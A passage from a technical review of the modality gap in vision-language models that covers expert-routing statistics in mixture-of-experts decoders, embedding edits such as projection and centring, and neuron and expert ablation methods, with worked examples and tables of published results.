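I(M; E) = Σ P(e) (1 − h(s))

where P(e) is the expert's share of the mixture and h(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s.

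| Expert | P(e given image) | P(e given text) | Balanced text share | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 9% | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 33% | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 91% | 0.154 |

Experts 2 and 3 each process one modality twice as often as the other, but together they account for only about a tenth of the information. The metric mainly reflects strong preferences in heavily used experts, so it can be low even when many experts have mild preferences.

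Routing mutual information can be zero even when routing depends on modality, because the metric counts each selected expert separately. Suppose a router picks two of four experts for each token. It sends image tokens to experts 1 and 2 half the time and to 3 and 4 the other half, and it sends text tokens to 1 and 3 or to 2 and 4 equally often. Each expert receives a quarter of each modality's selections, so the routing mutual information is zero, but the pair of experts always identifies the modality. A classifier that predicts modality from a token's complete set of experts would detect this dependence.

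### What the token mix does to the score

If a researcher instead pools all the logged tokens, each modality is weighted by its share of the data. The image-question pairs that Ge and colleagues ran through Qwen3-VL had 18 image tokens for every text token. With that mix, the four-expert layer's overall routing distribution is about (0.476, 0.292, 0.158, 0.074), which is close to the distribution for image tokens alone. Its entropy is 1.726 bits, and the routing mutual information falls from 0.345 to 0.078 bits, although the router behaves exactly as before.

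Most of this fall occurs because modality is less uncertain, so routing can reveal less about it. At 18 to 1, guessing "image" is right 95% of the time, and H(M), the maximum possible mutual information, is only 0.297 bits. Dividing the routing mutual information by H(M) corrects for this lower maximum and gives a score between 0 and 1.

The normalised score still depends somewhat on the mix, since it is 0.26 for the uneven mix and 0.35 for the even one. The division removes this dependence completely only in special cases. For example, the earlier three-expert layer scores 0.5 for any mix because each modality had one exclusive expert and both used the third equally. When experts have graded preferences, as in the four-expert layer, the proportions also affect how much information each choice of expert gives about the modality.

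The better remedy is to estimate P(E | image) and P(E | text) separately from all the available tokens, then combine them with weights of ½. This keeps all the image tokens, and the score no longer depends on the lengths of the inputs.

### How many selections are enough

Replacing the true probabilities in the formula with observed fractions gives the plug-in estimate. Like a measured centroid distance, it tends to be too high in a finite sample. When routing is nearly independent of modality, the excess is about

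bias ≈ (experts − 1)(modalities − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the total number of independent selections. The formula comes from a classical test of independence. When expert and modality are unrelated, 2N ln 2 times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is (experts − 1)(modalities − 1). For 128 experts, two modalities and 1,000 selections, the bias is 127/1,386, or 0.09 bits. A measured value of 0.1 would then be almost entirely noise.

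If the modalities have equal weights but different numbers of selections, nᵢ for images and nₜ for text, N in the formula becomes 4/(1/nᵢ + 1/nₜ). With 18,000 image selections and 1,000 text selections, N is about 3,800 and the bias is 0.02 bits. Adding images without more text cannot raise N above 4,000, so the amount of text usually limits the precision. Dividing by H(M) doesn't help, because it scales the bias and the score by the same factor.

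Comparing two random halves of the photographs with each other, and doing the same for the texts, gives an estimate of the bias that accounts for tokens from the same input not being independent. If routing is similar in the two modalities, the bias in the main comparison is about a quarter of the sum of the two split-half values. Shuffling modality labels over whole inputs tests whether routing depends on modality at all, but it overestimates the bias when that dependence is strong, because each shuffled group mixes photographs and texts and so varies more than the real groups do.

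The divergences of 0.2 to 0.5 bits that Ge and colleagues report are well above this noise. Their 600 image-question pairs produced 427,000 image tokens in Qwen3-VL and roughly 24,000 text tokens, a ratio of 18 to 1. Even if each question and each image counted as only one independent token with eight expert picks, the bias would be about 0.01 bits.

Small samples distort counts of exclusive experts even more. If text tokens used all 128 experts equally, a single ten-token caption would still miss about 52% of them, and those experts would appear to receive no text.

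### Exclusive experts in three models

LIMoE, published in 2022, had both specialised and shared experts. The three decoders of Ge and colleagues also have both, and they counted the specialised experts in two ways.

Their first count puts an expert on the vision side if its balanced text share is at most 5%, and on the text side if that share is at least 95%. Their second calls an expert vision-exclusive if image tokens use it more than ten times as often as text tokens do, and more often than the uniform rate of one over the number of experts in the layer. Text-exclusive experts meet the same conditions with the modalities swapped.

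| | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts in all layers | 6,144 | 1,664 | 3,840 |
| Balanced text share of at most 5% | 983 (16.0%) | 208 (12.5%) | 292 (7.6%) |
| Balanced text share of at least 95% | 89 (1.4%) | 9 (0.5%) | 521 (13.6%) |
| Vision-exclusive | 727 (11.8%) | 144 (8.7%) | 123 (3.2%) |
| Image selections on the 16 busiest experts per layer | 34% | 44% | 73% |
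| Effective number of experts per layer for image tokens | 96 of 128 | 55 of 64 | 35 of 128 |

The effective number in the last row is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of image routing. It equals the number of experts when all receive the same load, and is lower when a few receive most of the load.

An expert can meet either definition without meeting the other. A text share of 5% corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1, so the first definition requires a stronger preference, but it sets no minimum for use. In Qwen3-VL, 983 experts meet the stricter ratio and only 727 count as vision-exclusive, so at least 256 of the 983 receive no more than the uniform share of image selections. The same is true of at least 169 of 292 in Gemma-4.

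How lopsided Qwen3-VL appears also depends on the definition. When experts are classified by text share, image-leaning experts outnumber text-leaning ones 11 to 1. Under the ten-to-one rule, the ratio is 3.4 to 1, with 213 text-exclusive experts. Under both definitions, text-leaning experts are the larger group in Gemma-4 and the smaller one in the other two models.

A count of experts also doesn't measure their share of the routing. In Qwen3-VL, the 727 vision-exclusive experts receive 24.8% of image selections and 0.6% of text selections. Based on those averages, knowing only whether a selected expert belongs to this set gives about 0.12 bits of information about modality, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 bits from knowing exactly which expert it is. Differences between image and text routing among the remaining experts probably account for much of the gap.

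Most of the experts that Gemma-4 uses heavily for image tokens also process text. The 16 busiest experts for image tokens in each layer add up to 480 across the model. Of these, 84 are vision-exclusive and receive 13% of image selections. The other 396 are dual-use, meaning text tokens also use them, and they receive 60%. In Qwen3-VL, the vision-exclusive and dual-use groups receive similar shares, 16.5% and 17.7%. Selecting "vision experts" in Gemma-4 by exclusivity would therefore miss most of the experts that process its images, while selecting them by image load would mostly pick experts that also process text.

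### Different counts for the same model

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 462 experts in the same Qwen3-VL model have a text share of at most 5%. The text share here is the fraction of an expert's logged selections that come from text, without reweighting.

On the inputs of Ge and colleagues, 60% of all experts, or about 3,700, have a raw text share below 5%. This is almost entirely due to the token mix. With 18 image tokens per text token, an expert with no preference has a raw text share of 1/19, or 5.3%. An expert falls below 5% if its balanced share is below 48.6%, so the threshold separates experts that lean even slightly towards images from those that do not. Balancing the modalities reduces the count to 983.

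However, the mix of image and text tokens cannot explain the difference between 983 and 462. Marsili and colleagues sampled 3,840 image patches and 3,840 text tokens, so their raw share is already balanced. The mix also doesn't affect the order of the experts, because the raw share always rises with the balanced share, so the 462 experts with the lowest values are the same on either measure.

A more likely cause is the choice of inputs. Marsili and colleagues drew their sample from seven datasets, including medical images and questions on mathematics and science, whereas the other team used five visual perception benchmarks. More varied text is more likely to reach any given expert, so text tokens would leave fewer experts almost unused.

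Ge and colleagues found direct evidence that the kind of text affects routing. Vision-exclusive experts received 0.6% of text selections in image-question prompts but 1% to 4% in ordinary text. Some of this increase may be selection noise. Defining the vision-exclusive set on one group of inputs and measuring its load on another would remove that noise.

The measured routing also depends on which images are sampled. Marsili and colleagues compared the experts that Qwen3-VL uses for the 200 object classes in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Experts overlapped more between classes with related meanings, with a correlation of −0.38 between overlap and semantic distance across the 19,900 pairs of classes. A map of expert use made from street photographs may therefore not hold for X-rays. Computing the score within each domain and then averaging prevents differences in subject matter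 from affecting it.

Their distribution of text shares has two peaks, one at 0–5% and one at 60–65%, and they describe the second as text-leaning. If 24.8% of image selections go to experts that text hardly uses, only 75.2% go to the other experts, which receive 99.4% of text selections. The balanced text share of these other experts as a group is then 99.4/(99.4 + 75.2), or 57%. Part of the lean would therefore appear even if images and text were distributed identically over the shared experts, so the second peak is weak evidence that these experts specialise in text.

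### Routing converges with depth

A single number for the whole model hides differences between layers. In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 40-layer decoder, to produce one embedding per input for retrieval. Each layer has 256 experts and routes each token to 8 of them. They logged the model's routing for photographs, videos, document pages and text, using 16 inputs from each of ten categories of retrieval task.

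Routing differed most between input types in the early layers, where most active experts mainly served either vision or text. The difference shrank with depth as all inputs increasingly used a smaller set of shared experts, but it returned in the last layer, which produces the embedding.

Changing the task while keeping the input type made little difference in any layer. The distance between input types was about three times the distance between groups of the same type, which serves as the noise baseline. Cui and colleagues report a Jensen-Shannon distance, which usually means the square root of the divergence. If so, three times the distance is nine times the divergence, and the 0.2 to 0.5 bits in the other three models would correspond to distances of 0.45 to 0.71.

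They also found that photographs and videos used largely the same experts, while document pages and text followed more distinct routes. A document page is an image full of words, so a single "image" category would average its routing with the rather different routing of photographs.

Cui and colleagues say that the specialisation emerged during their fine-tuning, without a loss term for balancing the load on the experts, but their results suggest that much of it existed before fine-tuning. Freezing the pretrained router gave about the same retrieval score as training it (70.38 and 70.34). Fine-tuning can still change routing by changing the hidden states that the router receives, but measuring how much it did requires the same profile for the original model.

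### ASCII art as a test of modality

ASCII art uses text tokens to depict things as an image would, rather than describe them in words. Ge and colleagues used 300 concepts in several formats: ASCII art as text, the same art with the characters in each line shuffled, an image of the art, and a caption. For 27 of the concepts, they also had a photograph.

If the vision-exclusive experts processed depicted shapes in any format, ASCII art would reach them more often than captions do, and shuffling the art would reduce the effect. ASCII art did reach these experts much more often than captions of the same concepts, at 0.8 to 1.2 times the uniform rate in the three models. But shuffling the art barely changed its routing, with a divergence of only 0.011 to 0.014 bits between the intact and shuffled versions, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 bits between ASCII art and any other kind of text.

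Ge and colleagues conclude that the experts respond to runs of non-linguistic characters rather than to shapes. When they presented the art as an image, its tokens reached the vision-exclusive experts at above the uniform rate, as tokens from photographs do. Routing therefore depends on both the input format and, within text, the surface form. An expert that appears vision-exclusive when tested on ordinary sentences may still process other kinds of text.

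The test is less informative about visual content, because the model hardly recognised the ASCII art. Qwen3-VL chose the right concept out of four for 31.7% of the text versions, where guessing would give 25%. If it seldom extracts a shape from the characters, destroying the shape could not change its routing much, even if the experts do respond to shapes that the model perceives. The model recognised 56.2% of a set of 48 simple synthetic shapes drawn in ASCII. A fairer test would compare intact and shuffled versions of only the drawings that the model identifies correctly.

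### When training rewards specialisation

A model may have high routing mutual information because its developers trained for it. Bo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, divide the experts of each layer into eight bins and add a term to the training objective that rewards mutual information between modality and bin. They do this partly because fewer tokens have to move between processors when each processor holds experts that receive similar mixes of modalities.

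The term uses a modality score between 0 and 1 for each token instead of a fixed label, because image and text tokens become harder to tell apart in deeper layers. One version updates the score according to which tokens attend to which, and the other compares each hidden state with the typical image and text states in that layer.

Bo and colleagues define a Modality Specialization Index, the average of 2|s − ½| over all experts and layers, where s is the balanced text share. It is 0 if every expert processes both modalities equally and 1 if every expert processes only one. Unlike routing mutual information, it gives a rarely used expert the same weight as a heavily used one, and it is sensitive to mild preferences. The four-expert layer scores 0.58 on the index and 0.35 on routing mutual information, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

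The table shows the index for models built from the language model DeepSeekMoE, along with their average change in performance over 16 benchmarks.

| Training | Specialization index | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| No specialisation term | 0.177 | Reference |
| Bins and load balancing within each bin, no information term | 0.415 | +1.7% |
| Information term, soft scores from hidden-state statistics | 0.440 | +2.4% |
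| Information term, soft scores from attention | 0.487 | +3.5% |
| Information term, fixed modality labels | 0.904 | −0.3% |

The same architecture can have almost any degree of specialisation, depending on the training objective. A high index in a model trained with the information term shows that the training worked, but is not independent evidence that experts specialise by modality on their own. In the second row, changing only how training balances the load more than doubled the index. Evidence of emergent specialisation therefore has to come from models trained without a specialisation term, and even there load balancing can create exclusive experts. More specialisation also does not mean a better model, since fixed labels produced by far the highest index but slightly worse performance than no specialisation term.

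## Removing directions from the representation

Distances, CKA and routing statistics describe a model without changing it, so they can't show whether a gap affects what the model does. One way to find out is to edit the vectors so that the gap shrinks, then measure both the gap and the model's performance again. If the gap closes and performance holds, the model may not have used the separation. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the edit removed and on whether losing it could have changed performance on the task.

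### Four ways to edit a vector

Let z be a unit-length embedding from either modality and z̄ the mean embedding of that modality. Let v be a unit vector that separates the modalities, such as one along the line between their centroids. The dot product z·v is the position of z along v. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) distinguishes four operations that are often all called gap removal. The last column applies each one to the image embedding z = (0.8, 0.6), with v = (1, 0) and an image mean of (0.7, 0.2).

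| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offset subtraction | z − (z̄·v)v | (0.1, 0.6) |
| Projection | z − (z·v)v | (0, 0.6) |
| Renormalised projection | The projected vector divided by its length, √(1 − (z·v)²) | (0, 1) |
| Centring | z − z̄, rescaled to length one | (0.1, 0.4), rescaled to (0.24, 0.97) |

Offset subtraction removes the average image's position along v but keeps this image's deviation of 0.1 from that average. Projection removes both. Renormalised projection also rescales the remaining length from 0.6 to 1, so an image at (0.6, 0.8) would end up at the same point, (0, 1). Centring keeps the deviation along v but also subtracts 0.2 from the other coordinate, which is unrelated to v.

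Offset subtraction and projection always leave the same distance between the modality means. The average of z·v over a modality is z̄·v, so both operations move that modality's mean to z̄ − (z̄·v)v. They differ only in how the embeddings scatter around the new mean.

### Why three tasks respond differently

Sharma and Saxena defined v as the direction in which the pooled image and text embeddings vary the most. They estimated it on half of each dataset and edited the other half. Across 23 combinations of a CLIP or SigLIP encoder with a dataset, v accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared centroid distance. The difference between two centroids always lies along a single direction, and this result shows that it nearly coincides with the direction of greatest variance. The direction v was also stable in 62 of 63 comparisons between datasets.

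They then tested the edits on three tasks. Classification assigns a photograph to the class whose text embedding scores highest. Standard retrieval ranks only captions for a photograph, or only photographs for a caption. Mixed retrieval ranks images and texts together in one index. The table gives the average change from the unedited embeddings.

| Operation | Classification accuracy (points) | Standard retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG@10) |
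|---|---|---|---|
| Offset subtraction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Projection | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Renormalised projection | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Centring | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The remaining centroid distance was 0.05821 after offset subtraction and 0.05817 after projection. Sharma and Saxena conclude that a similar reduction of the gap does not imply similar behaviour. These two operations are weak evidence for that, because the distances are nearly equal as a result of the algebra above, and the operations also had almost the same effect on every task. Centring and renormalised projection are better evidence, since both bring the means together but change classification performance in opposite directions.

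The reason lies in how v contributes to a similarity score. For an image x and a text y, let x⊥ and y⊥ be the vectors that projection leaves. Then

x·y = x⊥·y⊥ + (x·v)(y·v)

In classification, subtracting the offset from the image embedding changes the score of class c by −(x̄·v)(y_c·v), where y_c is the class's text embedding. This change depends only on the class, not on the image. If all class texts had the same position along v, no prediction would change. Subtracting an offset from the texts instead would change all the class scores for a given image equally, without changing the predictions. A paper therefore has to state whether it edited the image or text embeddings.

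Centring the images removes a larger bias. Before rescaling, it lowers the score of class c by x̄·y_c, the class's average score over all images, so a class that scores highly with every image loses its advantage. Offset subtraction removes only the part of this advantage that lies along v. If that part and the rest were partly cancelling each other, removing it can leave a larger bias than the original. This may be why offset subtraction lowers accuracy while centring raises it.

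The effect of centring depends on the dataset. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), it ranged from −4.2 points on Flowers102 to +4.1 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, for an unedited CLIP model. The study also found that partial shifts along the gap lowered accuracy and concentrated the predictions on a few classes. Centring afterwards removed both effects, as expected if a class-wise bias caused them.

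Renormalisation affects standard retrieval most, because projection shortens each candidate by a different amount. Suppose that after projection one caption has a dot product of 0.30 with the query and a length of 0.9, and another has a dot product of 0.28 and a length of 0.8. Dividing by the lengths gives 0.33 and 0.35, so the second caption now ranks above the first. Captions that had a large component along v gain an advantage on every query.

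*TowerBridge* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this account. Removing the leading directions, one of them close to the gap direction, from a set of image-text encoders made a few captions appear in far more result lists. The share of top-ten places filled by these hub captions rose from 33% to 66%.

Sharma and Saxena tested the explanation by multiplying each candidate's score by a power of its remaining length. Mean recall had fallen from 0.851 to 0.707 after the edit, and this correction raised it to 0.844 when the exponent was predicted from the geometry of each configuration. A single exponent for all configurations reached 0.841, so predicting it for each one adds little on average. Undoing the division alone would give the ranking under plain projection, with its loss of 0.071. The correction recovers more because it also compensates for the missing product (x·v)(y·v).

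In mixed retrieval, where the candidates include both images and texts, the product of two embeddings' components along v sorts the candidates by modality. Two images lie on the same side along v, so the product raises their score relative to that of an image and a text. With unedited embeddings, NDCG@10 was 0.0002 in a larger set of 48 configurations, because candidates of the query's own modality ranked ahead of every relevant candidate of the other modality. Projection raised NDCG@10 to 0.216 and centring raised it to 0.242, whereas removing random directions did not change it.

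The starting score is so low partly because this test counts only items from the other modality as relevant. The benefit of projection doesn't depend on that scoring rule. On MixBench, where text queries search a collection of images, texts and documents that combine the two, projection raised NDCG@10 from 0.454 to 0.661.

As a check, Sharma and Saxena predicted the effects on a CLIP model with a different architecture before testing it. They got the sign right in 10 of 12 cases but got most of the sizes wrong.

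### Shifting embeddings and deleting coordinates

Earlier experiments used variants of these operations. Liang and colleagues moved each modality along the vector g = x̄ − ȳ and rescaled the result to length one:

x′ = (x − λg) / ‖x − λg‖ and y′ = (y + λg) / ‖y + λg‖

Before rescaling, λ = ½ makes the means coincide, and a negative λ widens the gap. On 5,000 COCO pairs, CLIP's contrastive loss at its learned temperature of 0.01 was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. But training had minimised much the same loss at the low temperature, so almost any edit should raise it. The experiment shows that the trained model's loss depends on the gap, but it doesn't show that a model trained without a gap would have a higher loss.

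Whether widening or narrowing the gap improved classification depended on the dataset. Widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%, while narrowing it raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 54.1% to 56.5%. Liang and colleagues report the best shift for each dataset, and the options include no shift, so the best result can't be worse than the original. Gains this small therefore need confirmation on separate data.

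They also found that widening the gap to 0.97 reduced the share of face photographs for which CLIP's top label was offensive, in all seven racial groups of the FairFace dataset. In the White group, the share fell from 15.7% to 13.7%. One simple explanation is the class bias described above, since a shift can lower the score of a label such as "thief" for every photograph.

Schrodi and colleagues sorted CLIP's coordinates by how much the image and text means differ, then set them to zero one after another, renormalising after each step. The gap between the modalities closed gradually. Performance dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered.

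Their small example shows how this can happen. The image is (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its own caption is (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02), and a wrong caption is (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45).

| Coordinates deleted | Cosine with own caption | Cosine with wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| First | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| First and second | 0.993 | 0.986 |

The large first coordinate is similar in all three vectors and dominates their cosines. Removing it and renormalising magnifies the small coordinates, and the second coordinate favours the wrong caption. Performance can therefore fall because of the remaining coordinates, even if the deleted one did not help tell captions apart.

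### Equal means, separate modalities

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried to remove everything specific to one modality. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. Each embedding used about 20 atoms. The training data were a million image-caption pairs from LAION, a large web collection, and an extra loss term encouraged each image and its caption to use the same atoms. They then identified the atoms that are active almost only for images or almost only for texts, and rebuilt every embedding without them.

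The table gives their results for the smaller of two CLIP models on LAION. Recall is the share of queries whose correct match ranks first. All rows use the autoencoder's reconstructions, which capture 84% of the variance in this model's embeddings.

| Edit | Distance between means | Wasserstein distance | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.723 | 0.679 | 0.882 |
| Centring | 0.009 | 0.686 | 0.898 |
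| Single-modality atoms removed | 0.040 | 0.355 | 0.760 |
| Means moved to their midpoint | 0.011 | 0.447 | 0.704 |
| Centring, then adding one random vector to everything | 0.017 | 0.220 | 0.745 |

Centring almost eliminates the distance between the means but leaves the Wasserstein distance unchanged. In the first row, the Wasserstein distance is smaller than the distance between the means, which is impossible with Euclidean distances. Dhimoïla and colleagues must have used another cost, perhaps one based on cosines, so the Wasserstein values are only comparable with one another.

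Even that comparison is limited. The lowest value, 0.220, comes from adding the same random vector to every embedding, which squeezes both modalities into one narrow cone without making them any more alike. Centring spreads the embeddings over the whole sphere, which adds sampling noise, so its value of 0.686 means little without a split-half baseline.

A nearest-neighbour test avoids most of this problem. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured how far each image and each caption lies from its tenth-nearest image. They scored how well these distances separate captions from images, with 1 meaning complete separation. An appendix applies this score and three of the metrics from earlier sections to six versions of CLIP's embeddings.

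| Edit | Distance between means | Linear separability | RMG | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 100% | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Centring | 0.00 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Projecting out each modality's own mean | 0.00 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Projecting out the difference between the means | 0.00 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Deleting the coordinates of Schrodi and colleagues | 0.22 | 100% | 0.46 | 0.98 |
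| Removing single-modality atoms | 0.01 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Centring removes the gap as measured by the distance between the means and by the linear classifier, but captions still lie in different places from images. Sharma and Saxena likewise found that the two distributions still differed after centring in 21 of their 23 combinations. Coordinate deletion left a clear gap on every metric in the table, so the performance drop that Schrodi and colleagues saw can't show what happens when the gap is fully closed.

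The estimated means also transferred poorly to other data. Dhimoïla and colleagues used the LAION means to centre CLIP's embeddings of COCO, which reduced the distance only from 0.812 to 0.354. Means estimated on COCO would have brought it close to zero, so a researcher who applies an edit to new data has to measure the gap again on that data. Removing the atoms transferred better and reduced the distance to 0.153.

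According to the abstract, removing these atoms collapses the gap without harming performance. On LAION, this is roughly true of the larger models. Recall stayed at 0.964 in the larger OpenCLIP model, for example, but fell from 0.882 to 0.760 in the small CLIP model. On COCO, recall fell in all six models, by between 0.030 and 0.104. Average accuracy on ImageNet classification rose by 0.007. Deleting equally active atoms that both modalities use could show whether the losses come from removing modality-specific content or from removing content in general.

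### When unchanged performance proves little

Some edits, such as shifting all the candidates by the same vector, as with the class texts above, can hardly change the result of a task, whatever information the model uses. Schrodi and colleagues averaged CLIP's text embeddings for each attribute, such as a colour, and shifted these averages towards the images. This raised their cosine similarity with the corresponding image averages from 0.388 to 0.858, but accuracy at recognising attributes only moved from 19.74% to 19.70%. The mathematics of the shift almost guarantees that accuracy will stay the same, so the stable accuracy is not evidence that the model ignores modality.

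Where an edit can change the ranking, the choice of candidates determines whether it does. Dhimoïla and colleagues split the query into a modality part w and a content part c, and compare two candidates y₁ and y₂. Before the edit, the difference between their scores is

c·(y₁ − y₂) + w·(y₁ − y₂)

Removing w reverses the order of two candidates only if the content term and the modality term have opposite signs and the modality term is larger in magnitude. Suppose the modality term is −0.02. If the wrong candidate is a photograph of a teapot and the content term is 0.05, the dog photograph scores higher with or without w. If the wrong candidate is a photograph of another dog on another beach and the content term is 0.01, removing w reverses the order. Performance on a test with easy alternatives can therefore stay stable when w is removed, even though w contributes to every score.

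Average accuracy can also change little even when many predictions change. In Sharma and Saxena's classification tests, offset subtraction lowered average accuracy only from 60.71% to 58.65%, but it changed 27% of the predictions. Predictions went from right to wrong for 7.8% of images, from wrong to right for 5.8%, and from one wrong class to another for about 13.5%. Counting changed predictions takes no extra computation and is a more direct test of whether the model used the direction.

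A drop in performance is also hard to interpret, since a direction can be necessary and still have too much influence. *TowerBridge* shrank a large set of directions, equal in number to a quarter of the embedding's dimensions, and measured the sum of six recall scores on COCO (maximum 600). Shrinking them by 10% raised the sum by 12.5 points, shrinking them by 30% lowered it by 7.9, and removing them lowered it by 124.1. Testing only complete removal would have suggested leaving these directions untouched. Shrinking the gap direction alone lowered the sum at every strength tested, but reductions below 25% were not tested.

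### Modality-specific modes in a decoder

In a decoder, many layers of computation follow the edit, so removing a direction can change what the model writes. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, edited the adapter's output in two speech models and two image models. He found the principal directions of these vectors, or modes, and compared how much text varies along each one:

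ρₖ = (variance of text vectors along mode k) / (variance of image or speech vectors along mode k)

Billa calls a mode modality-specific if ρₖ is below 0.5 and text-aligned otherwise. The ratio ρₖ depends on overall scale. If image vectors were twice as long as text vectors but otherwise had the same distribution, every ρₖ would be 0.25, so every mode would count as modality-specific.

He then projected out all the modality-specific modes and measured the change in the decoder's loss on 200 samples per model. As controls, he removed a similar number of text-aligned or randomly chosen modes. The two image models are both from the Prismatic family and share a design, but one uses DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and the other uses SigLIP, which was trained on images with captions.

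| Model | Modality-specific modes (share of variance) | Loss without them | Loss without text-aligned modes | Loss without random modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox (speech) | 11 (63.6%) | −1.4% | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio (speech) | 5 (97.6%) | −0.1% | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| Prismatic with DINOv2 | 53 (71.0%) | −11.1% | −0.1% | −5.1% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 14 (24.6%) | −0.5% | −0.7% | −0.2% |

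Removing the modality-specific modes improved predictions in every model, as measured by a lower loss. In Qwen2-Audio, removing five modes that held nearly all the variance did no harm, but removing five text-aligned modes that held only 1.8% of it raised the loss. This control makes the result stronger evidence than unchanged performance alone, because it shows that removing a few modes can worsen the loss.

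The large effect in the DINOv2 model is harder to interpret because removing random modes also lowered the loss, by about half as much. Billa attributes this smaller drop to the amount of variance removed. However, a random 53 of the model's 100 modes would include about 28 modality-specific ones, which could account for the whole drop. Drawing the random modes only from the text-aligned ones would avoid this overlap, and removing text-aligned modes hardly changed the loss.

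The edit sets the coordinate along each mode to zero, which removes its average as well as its variation. This may bring the mean image vector closer to the text vectors, and the improvement could come from that smaller offset. Setting each coordinate to its average instead would keep the offset and test the effect of removing the variation alone.

A decoder that ignores certain information may learn to use it with fine-tuning. Ultravox identified a speaker's emotion from six options with 17.3% accuracy, about what guessing would give, although a linear classifier could read the emotion from its final hidden states with 55.7% accuracy. Billa fine-tuned the language model on this task and left the encoder and adapter unchanged. Accuracy on held-out clips rose to 61.8%, so the adapter's output already contained usable information about emotion. The experiment doesn't show whether that information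 lay in the 11 modes whose removal had lowered the loss. Removing them from the fine-tuned model and testing emotion recognition again would answer that question.

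## Removing neurons, experts and attention paths

Ablation can remove directions from a network's vectors, but it can also remove the parts that compute those vectors, such as single neurons, whole experts or the attention links between tokens. Removing these parts is the most direct test of whether answers about images and answers about text depend on different components.

### Selecting and removing components

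The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the components using one set of inputs, for example all experts that image tokens strongly prefer.
2. Remove them and run the model on other inputs, with both image questions and text-only questions.
3. Compare each answer with the intact model's answer to the same question.
4. Repeat the removal with randomly chosen components, equal in number in each layer. This is the size-matched random control.

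A random control set must have the same number of units in each layer as the set being tested, because removing units may do less damage in some layers than in others. One random set isn't enough, since the damage varies from draw to draw. As with shuffled pairs, the number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. With five random sets, it cannot be below 1/6, or about 0.17.

Pairing the answers in the third step reduces the noise considerably. With 120 questions and 80% accuracy, the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the ablation changes whether the answer is right on only 5% of the questions, the paired difference has a standard error of about 2 points.

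### What takes the removed component's place

The rest of the network still expects an input from the missing component, so every ablation has to supply a replacement.

| Replacement | What the rest of the network receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the component | Zero may lie far outside the component's normal range |
| Mean | The component's average output over many inputs | The average may be a value that never occurs |
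| Another input's value | What the component would compute for, say, a different photograph | It supplies wrong information instead of none |
| Re-routing (experts only) | The output of the next-best experts | The substitutes may do the same work |

Setting a neuron, one coordinate inside a feed-forward block, to zero may make performance collapse even if the neuron carries no information about the input. For example, if its value is always between 9 and 11, zero is far outside the range that later layers received in training. Replacing the value with its mean of 10 avoids this problem. However, if a neuron is always either 0 or 10, the mean of 5 is a value it never takes. A value from another input is always one the neuron can take, but it may not fit with the values of the other neurons.

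Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, measured how much the replacement matters. They studied text-only models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as two additions that differ in one number. They scored each neuron by

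attribution = (z − z′) · g

where z and z′ are the neuron's activations on the two problems and g is the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with that activation. A high score requires both that the neuron responds to the difference and that its response affects the answer.

They then removed the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on the other tasks. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B. In each cell, the first number is the drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, and the second is the drop on tasks in other domains.

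| Domain of the removed neurons | Value from the paired problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three replacement methods lead to the same qualitative conclusion, but the size of the effect differs by up to a factor of eight. Using the value from the paired problem does the most damage because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Using zero does more damage than using the mean in two domains and less in the other two. The damage reported in different papers is therefore comparable only if the papers used the same replacement.

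Removing a large number of neurons can also make specialised components look general. When Han and colleagues widened the selection in the same model from the top 0.05% to the top 5%, the drop within a domain grew from 15.0 to 43.0 points, while the drop in other domains grew from 1.2 to 16.6. The ratio of the first drop to the second fell from 13 to 2.6.

### Double dissociation

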